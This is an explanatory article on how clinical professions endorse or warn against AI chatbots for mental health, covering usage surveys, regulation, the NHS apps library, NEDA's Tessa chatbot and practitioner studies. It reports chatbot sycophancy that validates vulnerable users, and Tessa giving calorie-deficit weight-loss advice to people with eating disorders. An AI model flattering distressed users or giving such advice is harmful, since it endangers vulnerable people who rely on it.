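# How clinical professions came to recommend or warn against general-purpose AI chatbots for mental health

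## What counts as an endorsement and what would count as safety evidence

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are conversational AI products that companies sell for information, work or entertainment. People also talk to them about anxiety, grief, loneliness and sometimes suicide, although their makers did not design them as treatment. Psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors, health services and regulators have each had to take a position on this use, usually after it had become common. Whether they have endorsed chatbots without evidence of safety depends on what counts as endorsement and evidence, and people use both words loosely.

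### Who uses chatbots for mental health, and why

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30, and 30% among uninsured people compared with 14% among insured people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts use among 12- to 21-year-olds at 19.2% in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional.

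Other surveys give quite different numbers, mostly because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 1 in 10 US adults use them for "emotional support". The figure was 37% in a British poll for the charity Mental Health UK that asked about "mental health or wellbeing", according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. "Wellbeing" includes much that no clinician would treat, which probably explains some of the gap.

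In surveys, users cite convenience more often than difficulty getting care as a reason for turning to chatbots, although difficulty getting care is the usual explanation and has some support. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Half a million children on mental health waiting lists in England* (2026) counts 550,610 children and young people waiting for treatment, 30% of them for more than two years. In KFF's survey, which covered physical and mental health together, 65% of users named speed as a major reason and 36% named privacy, compared with 19% who could not afford a provider and 18% (38% among users under 30) who had no provider or could not get an appointment. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for this purpose. Constant availability was the most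 common reason, at 63%, while 46.6% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person and 19.2% mentioned price. In the British poll, 24% of users cited long waiting times.

The argument that a chatbot is better than no care at all fits some users well, but a clinician cannot assume that it fits a particular patient. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that 60% of UK users had turned to a chatbot instead of formal support such as a GP or talking therapy. Of those, 18% could not get formal support, while 31% preferred the chatbot.

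### Products and intended use

What a product's maker built it for and what the maker claims it does both matter here. ChatGPT is general-purpose on both counts. A purpose-built system is software designed for mental health support or treatment. It may well contain the same kind of language model, with added controls. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of such systems and describes one that, when it detects talk of suicide or self-harm, bypasses ChatGPT and shows fixed replies that point to crisis lines. Designing a system for mental health does not guarantee that it will work as intended, though, and most of the crisis procedures in the 21 studies were underdeveloped.

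In the United States, an app's legal category depends on what its maker claims it does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and largely leaves products for healthy living alone. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app whose maker claims that it helps with relaxation or stress is a wellness app. If the maker claims that it helps treat an anxiety disorder, the app is outside the wellness policy, and the maker can expect to have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. A company can therefore sell a purpose-built system as a wellness app or seek authorisation for it as a device, depending largely on what it wants to claim. The policy also states that being in the wellness category does not mean anyone has shown a product to be safe or effective.

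The legal term for this is intended use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines it as the "objective intent" of those responsible for a product's labelling, which their claims, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution may show. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, so ChatGPT stays outside device regulation. But the same regulation allows a firm's knowledge of an unadvertised use to count as a sign of intent. OpenAI has such knowledge, having disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe. A regulator could try to build a case on that, but the FDA has never reviewed ChatGPT for this use. As of July 2026, it had authorised no AI-enabled device for mental health.

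Critics think the whole test is a poor fit. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that language models regularly function as mental health tools however they are labeled, and that many developers choose words like "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid device rules. Whether or not the critics are right, a clinician whose patient asks about ChatGPT has no regulator's decision for or against it to rely on.

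### A scale of endorsement

An endorsement is any act by which a clinician or institution lends its authority to the use of a tool. Endorsements vary a lot in strength, so "the profession approves" is vague until someone specifies how strong the endorsement is.

| Position | What the clinician or institution does | What a patient might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Advises against the use | "Please don't use ChatGPT for this." |
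| Silence | Takes no position | Nothing |
| Permission | Raises no objection | "I don't mind if you do." |
| Instructions for safer use | Explains how to limit the risk | "If you use it, don't rely on it in a crisis." |
| Conditional endorsement | Approves within limits of role, patient or setting | "It can help between our sessions, but it can't replace them." |
| Recommendation | Advises the use | "Try ChatGPT for your anxiety." |

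Permission is the weakest form of endorsement. Silence does not count as endorsement, but it is probably the most common position, since many clinicians do not know that their patients use chatbots. RAND found that 63% of young users had told nobody about their use. Of the 42 Belgian students who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist.

Instructions for safer use are the hardest to classify. Mind published guidance on using AI for mental health on the same day that it warned about the practice. The two are consistent, because people who are going to use a chatbot anyway are better off knowing the risks. Still, someone who reads only the guidance may take it as approval from a trusted charity.

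A single document can also fall at several points on the scale. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, an account of an expert panel in January 2026, approves of ChatGPT and Gemini for pointing people to mental health resources, urges caution about emotional support, and rejects chatbots for diagnosis and crisis intervention. It adds that these are the speakers' views and not necessarily the Academy's. Citing it as "the Academy endorses ChatGPT" would attribute the speakers' views to the Academy and omit that they approved of ChatGPT only for pointing people to resources.

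Conditional endorsements usually describe chatbots as an "adjunct", meaning an addition to treatment. In *The Digital Mirror*, Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) endorse generative AI as an adjunct to therapy under strict supervision by clinicians, never as a replacement. But people mostly use ChatGPT with no clinician present, and often without any clinician knowing, so this condition may cover very little actual use. Outright recommendations seem uncommon. Three of the 73 Belgian students cited someone else's advice as a reason for using a chatbot, and the survey does not identify who gave it.

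### How professional bodies make their guidance

Statements at the same point on the scale can differ in how much work went into them. A health advisory is relatively quick to produce. An organisation brings together experts, who read the available research and publish their judgement, sometimes within months. They need not review the evidence systematically, and on a new technology there may be little to review.

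A position statement sets out what an organisation believes or wants, often on a matter of policy. Typically a committee drafts it and a governing body approves it. This process shows that the organisation agrees with the text, but not that the text is right. Such statements can have effects well outside the profession. For example, under the FDA's wellness policy, a company may link a healthy habit to a chronic disease if the link is generally accepted, and official statements by professional organisations count towards acceptance.

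A clinical practice guideline takes much longer to produce. A panel first decides which patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes to consider. Researchers then search for every relevant study and grade their confidence in the results, and the panel ties the strength of each recommendation to those grades. A panel assessing ChatGPT today would have little evidence to grade, since most clinical trials of mental health chatbots test purpose-built systems.

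Professional bodies may still have reason to speak before the trials arrive. A warning can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a recommendation, because a body that recommends a tool takes on some responsibility for what the tool does. But some people who heed a warning will have no other source of help, and a body that doesn't know the rate of harm cannot tell them how much risk they are avoiding.

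### Satisfaction, quality, symptoms and harm

Supporters of chatbots can cite plenty of evidence, but most of it does not concern safety. The most common kind is user satisfaction. In RAND's survey, 92% of young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. KFF found that 85% of adult users were at least somewhat satisfied with the mental health answers they got, though only 27% were very satisfied. The wider public is more doubtful. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% think the opposite, and a third are unsure.

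Satisfaction is an especially bad guide here because of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with and validate the user. RAND's researchers caution that the 92% may reflect flattery rather than good advice. Therapists disagree with their clients fairly often. Cavalera and colleagues describe "calibrated mismatches", in which the therapist deliberately offers a different reading of events so that the client can see their own view as one among several. A chatbot that mirrors the client doesn't do this, and the client may well enjoy the conversation more. For someone with delusional beliefs, agreement can itself be harmful, and a survey would record it as a good rating.

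Ratings of reply quality avoid that problem because they come from experts instead of users. Researchers typically give a chatbot a written case and ask clinicians to judge its reply. Cavalera and colleagues cite one such comparison of ChatGPT-4 with physicians on psychiatric cases. The model did well at structuring cases, listing possible diagnoses and suggesting treatment, but worse at in-depth interviewing, risk assessment and monitoring side effects, which matter most for safety. High marks for a written answer can't show whether a distressed person would have given the chatbot the facts it needed, or what that person would have done next.

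Trials that measure symptom change come closer to what a clinician wants to know. In the best-known one, 210 people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a generative chatbot for a month or stayed on a waiting list, and the chatbot group's symptoms fell significantly more. Cavalera and colleagues point out that participants and staff knew who had the chatbot, and that no group received active therapy from a human. In another trial, with 104 women in conflict zones, a chatbot reduced anxiety, but intensive psychotherapy reduced it more. These benefits are real, but the chatbot in the 210-person trial was purpose-built, so the result does not carry over to ChatGPT, and a few people could get much worse even when the average improves.

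Safety evidence is data on how often a tool harms people or fails them in a crisis, under conditions close to real use. It requires counts of both harms and uses. Mind can supply part of the first count. It had no safeguarding concerns involving AI before 2026, but since January nearly 10% of all its safeguarding concerns have involved AI. The change is worrying, but it can't be turned into a rate without the number of users. *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025) cites a survey that does give rates. Among people who used language models for psychological support, 9.0% reported harmful responses and 63.4% said their mental health had improved. Both figures depend on users' own judgement, and a user who made a bad decision on a chatbot's advice might not report the response as harmful.

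Olisaeloka and colleagues found little systematic monitoring of adverse events even in their 21 studies of purpose-built systems, and the recorded failures included missed suicidal thoughts. On the National Academy of Medicine panel, the psychiatrist John Torous raised a more basic problem, that researchers have neither an agreed list of harms nor methods for measuring them.

### What a run of clean conversations can prove

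Suppose a clinician tries a chatbot, sees nothing harmful and concludes that it is safe enough to suggest to patients. A short calculation gives the strength of that evidence. Let *p* be the true share of conversations that cause harm. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

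(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Conversations, all without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut is inaccurate for very small *n*, but the full equation still works. With *n* = 1, the equation gives *p* = 0.95, so one good conversation rules out only harm rates above 95%. A chatbot that harmed nine users in ten would still pass a one-conversation test one time in ten.

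Showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 conversations without harm. Clinical trials are much smaller than that. If all 210 people in the trial above had used the chatbot and none had been harmed, the upper bound on the share of people harmed would still have been about 1.4%. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. A million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, so if each had only one conversation, that rate would mean about a thousand people harmed every week.

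The calculation also assumes favorable conditions. If testing finds a single harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and meeting the target of 1 in 1,000 takes some 4,700 conversations. Those conversations have to be independent and resemble those of real patients. A clinician who types in a dozen variations on one sensible question learns little more than the first one showed. The conversations also have to be long enough. The National Academy of Medicine panel wanted developers to limit long conversations because harmful ideas can grow in them, and a tester who stops after five minutes will miss this. When the company replaces the model, the old results no longer apply to the product patients are using.

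## Two earlier endorsements that were withdrawn

Before the dispute over ChatGPT, at least two health organisations had endorsed software for mental health and then withdrawn the endorsement. The National Health Service (NHS) in England ran a Health Apps Library from March 2013 to October 2015. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US non-profit, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website from February 2022 to May 2023. Both endorsements seemed reasonable at first, since the NHS had a clinical review team and NEDA had a randomised trial.

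### How an app got into the NHS library

The library was a set of pages on the NHS Choices website that listed apps patients could use on their own or at a professional's suggestion. According to the NHS's description of its review, quoted in iMedicalApps (2015), staff first checked that an app was relevant to people living in England, complied with data protection law and agreed with trusted sources of information. A "clinical assurance team" of doctors, nurses and safety specialists then looked for ways the app might harm someone's health, and worked with the developer until they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

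Developers did not have to show that an app worked, as Digital Health News reported after the closure. The reviewers relied largely on what developers told them about privacy. *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues, 2015) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that developers only had to declare what data the app transmitted and show registration with the UK's data protection regulator.

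The number of apps made thorough review harder. The library held 88 in July 2013 and, by The Conversation's count, 220 when it closed. Diarmaid Crean, a Public Health England official who was helping to design its replacement, admitted that the library's staff, "once hit by volume", had lowered their standards so far that many apps got in without a thorough appraisal. A member of the team behind one of the first apps similarly recalled, in a comment on National Elf Service's *Depression Apps*, plenty of paperwork and very little visible clinical input.

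An NHS spokesman told The Register (2015) that the scheme did not formally "accredit" apps. But the NHS also said that it "reviews and recommends" them, and recommendation is the strongest form of endorsement. Phil Booth, of the privacy campaign medConfidential, objected when NHS England later described the library as a pilot. He said the NHS should have stated in big red letters on every page that it was a pilot, because people would otherwise take a listing as a full endorsement.

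### What researchers found in the approved apps

Leigh and Flatt (2015), in *App-based psychological interventions*, looked for the evidence behind the library's 27 mental health apps, 14 of which were for depression and anxiety. Leigh later explained in a reply to readers that they collected each app's claims from the library, the app stores and the app's own website, and accepted any evidence for those claims, from a simple report of users' symptoms to a randomised trial. Four of the 14 depression and anxiety apps had outcomes reported by patients. Two of the 14 used validated measures such as the GAD-7 and PHQ-9, the questionnaires the NHS routinely uses to score anxiety and depression.

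Leigh and Flatt concluded that the true clinical value of more than 85% of the apps was impossible to determine. The figure was easy to misread in the headlines that repeated it. It refers to 12 of the 14 apps for depression and anxiety, out of 27 apps in total, and it means that evidence was missing, not that the apps had failed a test. The article is a short perspective rather than a systematic review, and Flatt was a director of a company that delivered therapy through technology. Still, the counts are simple, and the article set a low bar for evidence.

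At least one of the approved apps, Big White Wall, had some evidence of benefit. Its users had a reported recovery rate of 58%, against 44% for the NHS's own talking-therapy programme over the same period. This evidence is weak, because the two groups may have differed in ways that explain the gap, but most of the other apps had less, and all of them carried the same NHS approval.

Huckvale and colleagues tested what the apps did with personal data. The library held 88 apps in July 2013, and the researchers managed to run 79 of them. They used those 79 for six months with invented patient details and intercepted everything the apps sent.

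| Finding | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Sent information to online services | 70 of 79 |
| Had some form of privacy policy | 53 of 79 |
| Kept personal or sensitive information on the phone unencrypted | 42 of 79 |
| Sent identifying information without encryption | 23 of the 35 that sent any |
| Sent identifying and health information together without encryption | 4 of 79 |
| Sent personal information that their privacy policy did not mention | 38 of the 49 that had a policy and sent data |
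| Allowed access to users' data without authorisation | 2 of 79 |

The researchers saw no sign of malice, and no app sent anything that its policy had expressly ruled out. The faults were ordinary and took little technical knowledge to find, so NHS reviewers could probably have caught many of them by testing the apps instead of asking the developers. The counts describe the library four months after its launch, and the testers installed no updates during the six months. Huckvale and colleagues warn that newer versions might behave differently. They had told the library about the vulnerabilities in November 2014. By the time the study appeared, the NHS had removed the apps that leaked most, according to the BBC's *NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data*.

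NHS England closed the library on 16 October 2015, saying that a period of testing had ended. Computer Weekly understood that the government was mainly making way for a new endorsement scheme, and that the privacy study was not the reason. In April 2017, NHS Digital launched a test version of a successor, which the NHS has since closed too.

Neither study counted injuries, because Leigh and Flatt were looking for benefit and Huckvale and colleagues were looking for data leaks. The NHS could not have worked out a rate of harm either, since it knew the library got about 12,000 hits a month but had no download figures. Booth compared the NHS's standard to a phase I drug trial, in which researchers establish little more than that a drug won't kill you. The comparison was generous to the NHS, since researchers in a phase I trial do record what happens to the people who take the drug.

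### The scripted Tessa and its trial

Tessa started with much better evidence than most of the library's apps. Researchers at Stanford, Washington University in St. Louis and other universities already had an online programme for preventing eating disorders, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It worked better when a human moderator guided the participants, but moderators cost too much to reach many people. With funding from NEDA, the researchers built a chatbot to do part of the moderator's job, using a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

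*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa worked. Tessa was rule-based, meaning that the software chose among replies people had written in advance. It led users through an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of thinness. When a user asked something the script did not cover, Tessa gave a stock apology ("I don't have a good answer for that yet") and went back to the script.

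Prewritten replies could still go badly wrong. One user, asked to list some good qualities, wrote about hating their appearance and having no friends, and got the reply "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another, asked for a small healthy eating goal, typed "Don't eat" and was praised for working hard. Over six months, the team spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts, which held some 52,000 comments from 2,409 users, and rewrote replies as they went. The rewrites did not fix every problem. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question but still did not address the plan to stop eating.

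The trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), enrolled 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Tessa and half stayed on a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by a small margin of 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. Overall eating disorder symptoms were lower with Tessa at three months but not at six. Depression, anxiety and belief in the thin ideal changed no more with Tessa than on the waiting list. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59).

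Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's board, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary", because a waiting-list control can't show how Tessa compares with other help. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Even if none of the 352 women in the Tessa group had been harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm would have been about 0.9% by the rule of three.

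NEDA adopted Tessa within weeks of publication. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led the trial, called it the fastest move from research to practice she had ever seen. NEDA planned to offer Tessa to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at risk, although the researchers had designed it for prevention and screened out women who already had a disorder.

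### The upgrade and the weight-loss advice

In 2022 Cass changed Tessa, allowing it to compose new answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

This made some sense as a product decision. Chan and colleagues had found that Tessa's most common problem was that it couldn't handle unexpected messages, and they had suggested an AI-driven version as a later step if the scripted one proved effective. But this limitation had also protected users of the version tested in the trial, because a chatbot that can only apologise when asked about calories cannot give someone a calorie target.

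NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Rauws maintains that NEDA's contract covered it, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA and that NEDA would have refused. In October 2022 NEDA had passed on a warning from the head of another eating disorder charity, with screenshots in which Tessa urged her to eat "healthy" snacks instead of chips. Rauws says this text came from the human-written script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson could not identify the incident.

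The failure became public at the end of May 2023, as NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa. KFF Health News reported that helpline staff and volunteers could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that some messages waited six to 11 days for an answer. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had herself had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa's replies soon included advice to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories.

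Others, including Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got similar results. Conason told the chatbot that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised against losing weight. When she asked how many calories to cut, the answer was again 500 to 1,000 a day, according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). Maxwell pointed out that such advice might sound benign to most people. A rater without training in eating disorders could well have rated it highly.

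NEDA's vice-president for communications first commented on Maxwell's post that the claim was "a flat out lie", then, by Maxwell's account, asked for screenshots and deleted the comments. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell supplied the screenshots. According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA also blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, although Maxwell's opening question was an ordinary one. Thompson insisted that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming", but Rauws later confirmed the generative feature. Fitzsimmons-Craft told WIRED, in *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), that she did not know how the advice had got into Tessa. NEDA and Cass both apologised.

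Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* reported that Thompson still pointed to the randomised trial with 700 women after the suspension. The women in that trial had not used the product that NEDA took down. Thompson also mentioned that more than 2,500 people had chatted with Tessa before the complaints. That number can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the known bad answers came from people testing the chatbot and nobody had followed up with ordinary users.

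### Evidence belongs to a version

Most of the apps the NHS approved had little evidence behind them, and the NHS could have prevented this by asking for more before listing them. That would not have helped NEDA, whose chatbot had been tested in a trial. NEDA needed to know when the chatbot changed and to have someone test it again. Chan and colleagues had given developers similar advice, to keep reading transcripts even after a chatbot is finished, because any change can introduce new faults.

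A general-purpose chatbot currently looks more like an app in the NHS library than like Tessa. A clinician who recommends ChatGPT for anxiety is endorsing a product that its maker has not shown to be safe or effective for that purpose. If researchers ran a good trial of ChatGPT, the clinician would be in NEDA's position, because the product could change after the trial. Tessa's trial followed women for six months, and Cass had changed the chatbot within about a year of publication. If a company replaces its model faster than researchers can finish and publish a trial, patients will always be using a version that has not been through one.

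The clinician would also have less control than NEDA had. NEDA had a contract with Cass and could remove Tessa from its site in a day. A psychologist who has suggested ChatGPT to 20 patients has no such contract, has no transcripts to read, and cannot switch the product off. The psychologist can only contact the patients and withdraw the advice. Generative systems are also harder to check. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, Travers and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that sells one, describes them as more flexible than scripted chatbots but less predictable.

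Earlier evidence still applies after an update unless the change affects what the trial measured. A new colour scheme wouldn't have affected Tessa's results, but letting it compose its own answers about food obviously could. Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be too strict, because hardly any software could then have evidence behind it, and a new model may well be safer than the one researchers tested. But a clinician will often have no way to tell which kind of change a company has made to a general-purpose chatbot.

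Researchers can narrow the gap by studying products after release. For *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of JEM, a chatbot for people with body image and eating concerns, over its first six months of real-world use. JEM is easier to study because it is rule-based, so its replies stay the same until someone rewrites them.

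## An eleven-minute demonstration and willingness to recommend

The NHS and NEDA decided as institutions, but a patient who wonders about ChatGPT will usually ask one clinician. Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health*, tested whether a short demonstration changes the clinician's answer. They asked 23 Australian practitioners how likely they were to recommend a chatbot to a client, played them an 11-minute recording of one, and asked again. Average willingness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale, although the recording included no data on how often chatbots harm people.

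### The recording and the question

The interviews took place over Zoom between May and August 2024. The researchers recruited participants through professional forums, their university, and friends and family. Most participants were psychologists or counsellors. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from the same interviews.

The researchers built the chatbot with OpenAI's GPT-4o and made a silent screen recording of it with a fictional client, Saman, who had recently moved from Sri Lanka and thought he might be depressed. The chatbot took Saman through triage, an assessment, enrolment at a clinic, counselling and a gratitude exercise. When he disclosed suicidal thoughts, it suggested that he contact Lifeline, an Australian crisis service. In the last part, Saman's therapist used the chatbot to summarise case notes, find literature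 and plan sessions.

Participants answered "How likely are you to recommend a chatbot to a client?" on a scale from 1 (highly unlikely) to 4 (highly likely). The researchers told them to think of generative chatbots for mental health support in general, not the one in the recording. A participant could therefore have been thinking of ChatGPT, a purpose-built system, or no particular chatbot.

Between the two ratings, participants picked the most useful of 11 possible uses, rated 18 statements about benefits and risks, and discussed how chatbots handle crises. They then watched the recording. The study had no comparison group that did everything except watch, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the recording and how much from the rest of the 45-minute interview.

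### How many people became more willing

The mean rating rose from 2.09 to 2.64 among the 22 participants who gave ratings (the one other participant answered "I don't know"). A paired *t* test, which compares each person's second answer with their first, gave *t*(21) = 3.20 and a one-tailed *p* of .002. The effect size, *d* = 0.68, is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. From these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the mean change is roughly 0.2 to 0.9 points. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

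In the abstract, Goldie and colleagues attach the figure "19/23, 83%" to this increase. In the body of the article, they refer to ten participants whose likelihood of recommending a chatbot rose. Simple arithmetic settles which number can be right. A mean rise of 0.545 across 22 people makes a total of 12 points. The *t* value then gives the standard deviation of the changes:

0.545 × √22 / 3.20 ≈ 0.80

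From that, the squares of the individual changes must add up to about 20:

21 × 0.80² + 22 × 0.545² ≈ 20

Ratings on this scale change in whole points, so if 19 people's ratings had risen, they would have added at least 19 to each total. The other three people could not have lowered the first total by seven or more while adding only about one to the second. A count of ten fits both totals exactly if seven ratings rose by one point, three rose by two, one fell by one and 11 stayed the same. The 83% therefore cannot be the share of participants who became more willing, which was 45%.

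Judging by the published means and standard deviations, between seven and ten of the 22 participants must have answered "highly unlikely" before the recording. Afterwards one did, nine chose 2, nine chose 3 and three chose "highly likely". Most of the change therefore came from people moving away from "highly unlikely", and few ended up keen to recommend a chatbot.

Goldie and colleagues counted the 12 people who chose 3 or 4 as likely to recommend a chatbot. That is 55%, with a confidence interval from about 32% to 76%, so the study can't show whether most practitioners would recommend one. The interval also assumes a random sample, but people who like AI may have been more likely to volunteer.

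### What the practitioners told the interviewers

Only one of the 23 participants had used an AI chatbot for mental health support, personally or with a client. The other 22 were apparently seeing a generative chatbot in a mental health setting for the first time when they watched the recording. Many thought it was best used for administrative work, and 15 put writing case notes among their top three uses.

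Their willingness to recommend a chatbot was usually conditional. They were more open to it for stress, sleep problems and life changes than for trauma or suicidal intent, and some would suggest it only to younger clients. One participant thought chatbots could serve as an emergency contact, a use close to what the National Academy of Medicine's panel later rejected. The same participant compared recommending them to recommending "unapproved treatments that we can't be fully confident in", and worried about liability.

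Of the ten who became more willing, four also became more worried about clients' safety. One was "spooked by how the AI responded" when Saman expressed suicidal thoughts. Another objected that "all he was left with was a phone number" and wanted the chatbot to put him through to Lifeline directly. But a third, who had watched the same conversation, was "quite happy" with how the chatbot dealt with severe problems and pleased that it did not rush to a diagnosis.

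Hipgrave and colleagues asked about harm before playing the recording. On average, participants disagreed that chatbots might suggest harmful or illegal activities, rating the statement 1.80 out of 4, even though the chatbot Tessa had given weight-loss advice only a year earlier.

### Why willingness might have risen

The most favourable explanation is that participants learned something. Several told the interviewers that they now better understood what a chatbot could do, especially in screening, triage and case notes. That is real knowledge, but much of it concerns the therapist's paperwork, which has little bearing on whether a client should use a chatbot. The one conversation they saw was also prepared by the researchers, and it provides next to no evidence of safety.

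Novelty could also have affected willingness to recommend. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two tools in each pair differed only in looks and in a label, "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the one labelled "new". Goldie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not ask their participants again weeks later, when any enthusiasm for something new would have had time to fade.

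Participants may also have wanted to please the interviewers, who had built the chatbot and whom many of them knew directly or through mutual connections. In *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this kind of pressure in 450 interviews in Bangalore. When they played the same video on two identical phones, interviewees were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they associated with the interviewer. The interviewees were rickshaw drivers and university students, so the effect may differ in size for clinicians. It also matters whether the Australian participants knew who had made the recording, and Hipgrave and colleagues contradict themselves on this. They write that participants knew, and then that the interviewers revealed it only if it came up at the end of the interview.

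One result suggests that novelty and politeness do not fully explain the increased willingness to recommend chatbots. Participants also rated, before and after the recording, whether the benefits of chatbots outweigh the risks. Novelty or politeness should have raised these ratings too, but the mean fell from 2.59 to 2.46, a change well within chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest rise. Most likely, some practitioners could now picture a client or a task that a chatbot might suit, but did not think chatbots were any safer. That would also explain why four people became both more willing to recommend chatbots and more worried.

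The scale's lack of a neutral option is more of a problem for the 55% than for the rise in the average. Participants used the same scale both times, so the missing option can't by itself have raised the average. But 18 of the 22 finished on 2 or 3, the two options on either side of neutral. If just one of the nine who chose 3 had really been undecided, there would have been no majority.

### "Within the next five years"

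An earlier survey found far more enthusiasm. Sweeney, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Can Chatbots Help Support a Person’s Mental Health?*, surveyed 100 mental health professionals and experts in Northern Ireland, Ireland, Scotland, Sweden and Finland. Of the respondents, 80% thought they were likely to prescribe mental health chatbots to clients within the next five years (24% "very likely" and 56% "somewhat likely").

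Goldie and colleagues attribute the gap between 80% and their own 55% to the five-year horizon, which is surely part of the explanation. A clinician who would refuse today can still answer "somewhat likely", because within five years someone may have built a better product, run the trials or won a regulator's approval. A single prescription at any point in those five years would also make the prediction true. The answer is a forecast, so it can't count as approval of anything that existed when the clinician gave it.

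The two surveys also differ in other ways. Sweeney and colleagues published more than a year before ChatGPT's release and asked about chatbots made for mental health, such as Woebot. Most of their respondents had neither heard of nor used the products on the list, and 86% believed that chatbots cannot adequately understand or display emotion. Many respondents had links to a project that was building its own chatbot. They had not just watched a demonstration, so the fairer comparison is with the Australians' first rating. Goldie and colleagues do not report how many were likely to recommend a chatbot at that stage, but their averages imply between five and 11 of the 22, or 23% to 50%.

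Willingness drops much further when researchers name the product and the purpose. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 23 licensed US therapists rated answers to questions that people had posted on a counselling site. They were not told that AI had written any of the answers, and they generally rated those from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama above those by other therapists, including on professional acceptability. Yet only about a quarter would recommend language models to patients even for general information. For the kind of advice given in a therapy session, one therapist was "somewhat likely" to recommend them and 70% were "extremely unlikely".

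| Survey | What clinicians would recommend or prescribe | When | Share likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney and colleagues | Mental health chatbots | Within five years | 80% |
| Goldie and colleagues | "A chatbot", purpose left open | Now, after the recording | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models, for general information | Now | About 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Language models, for therapy-like advice | Now | 4% |

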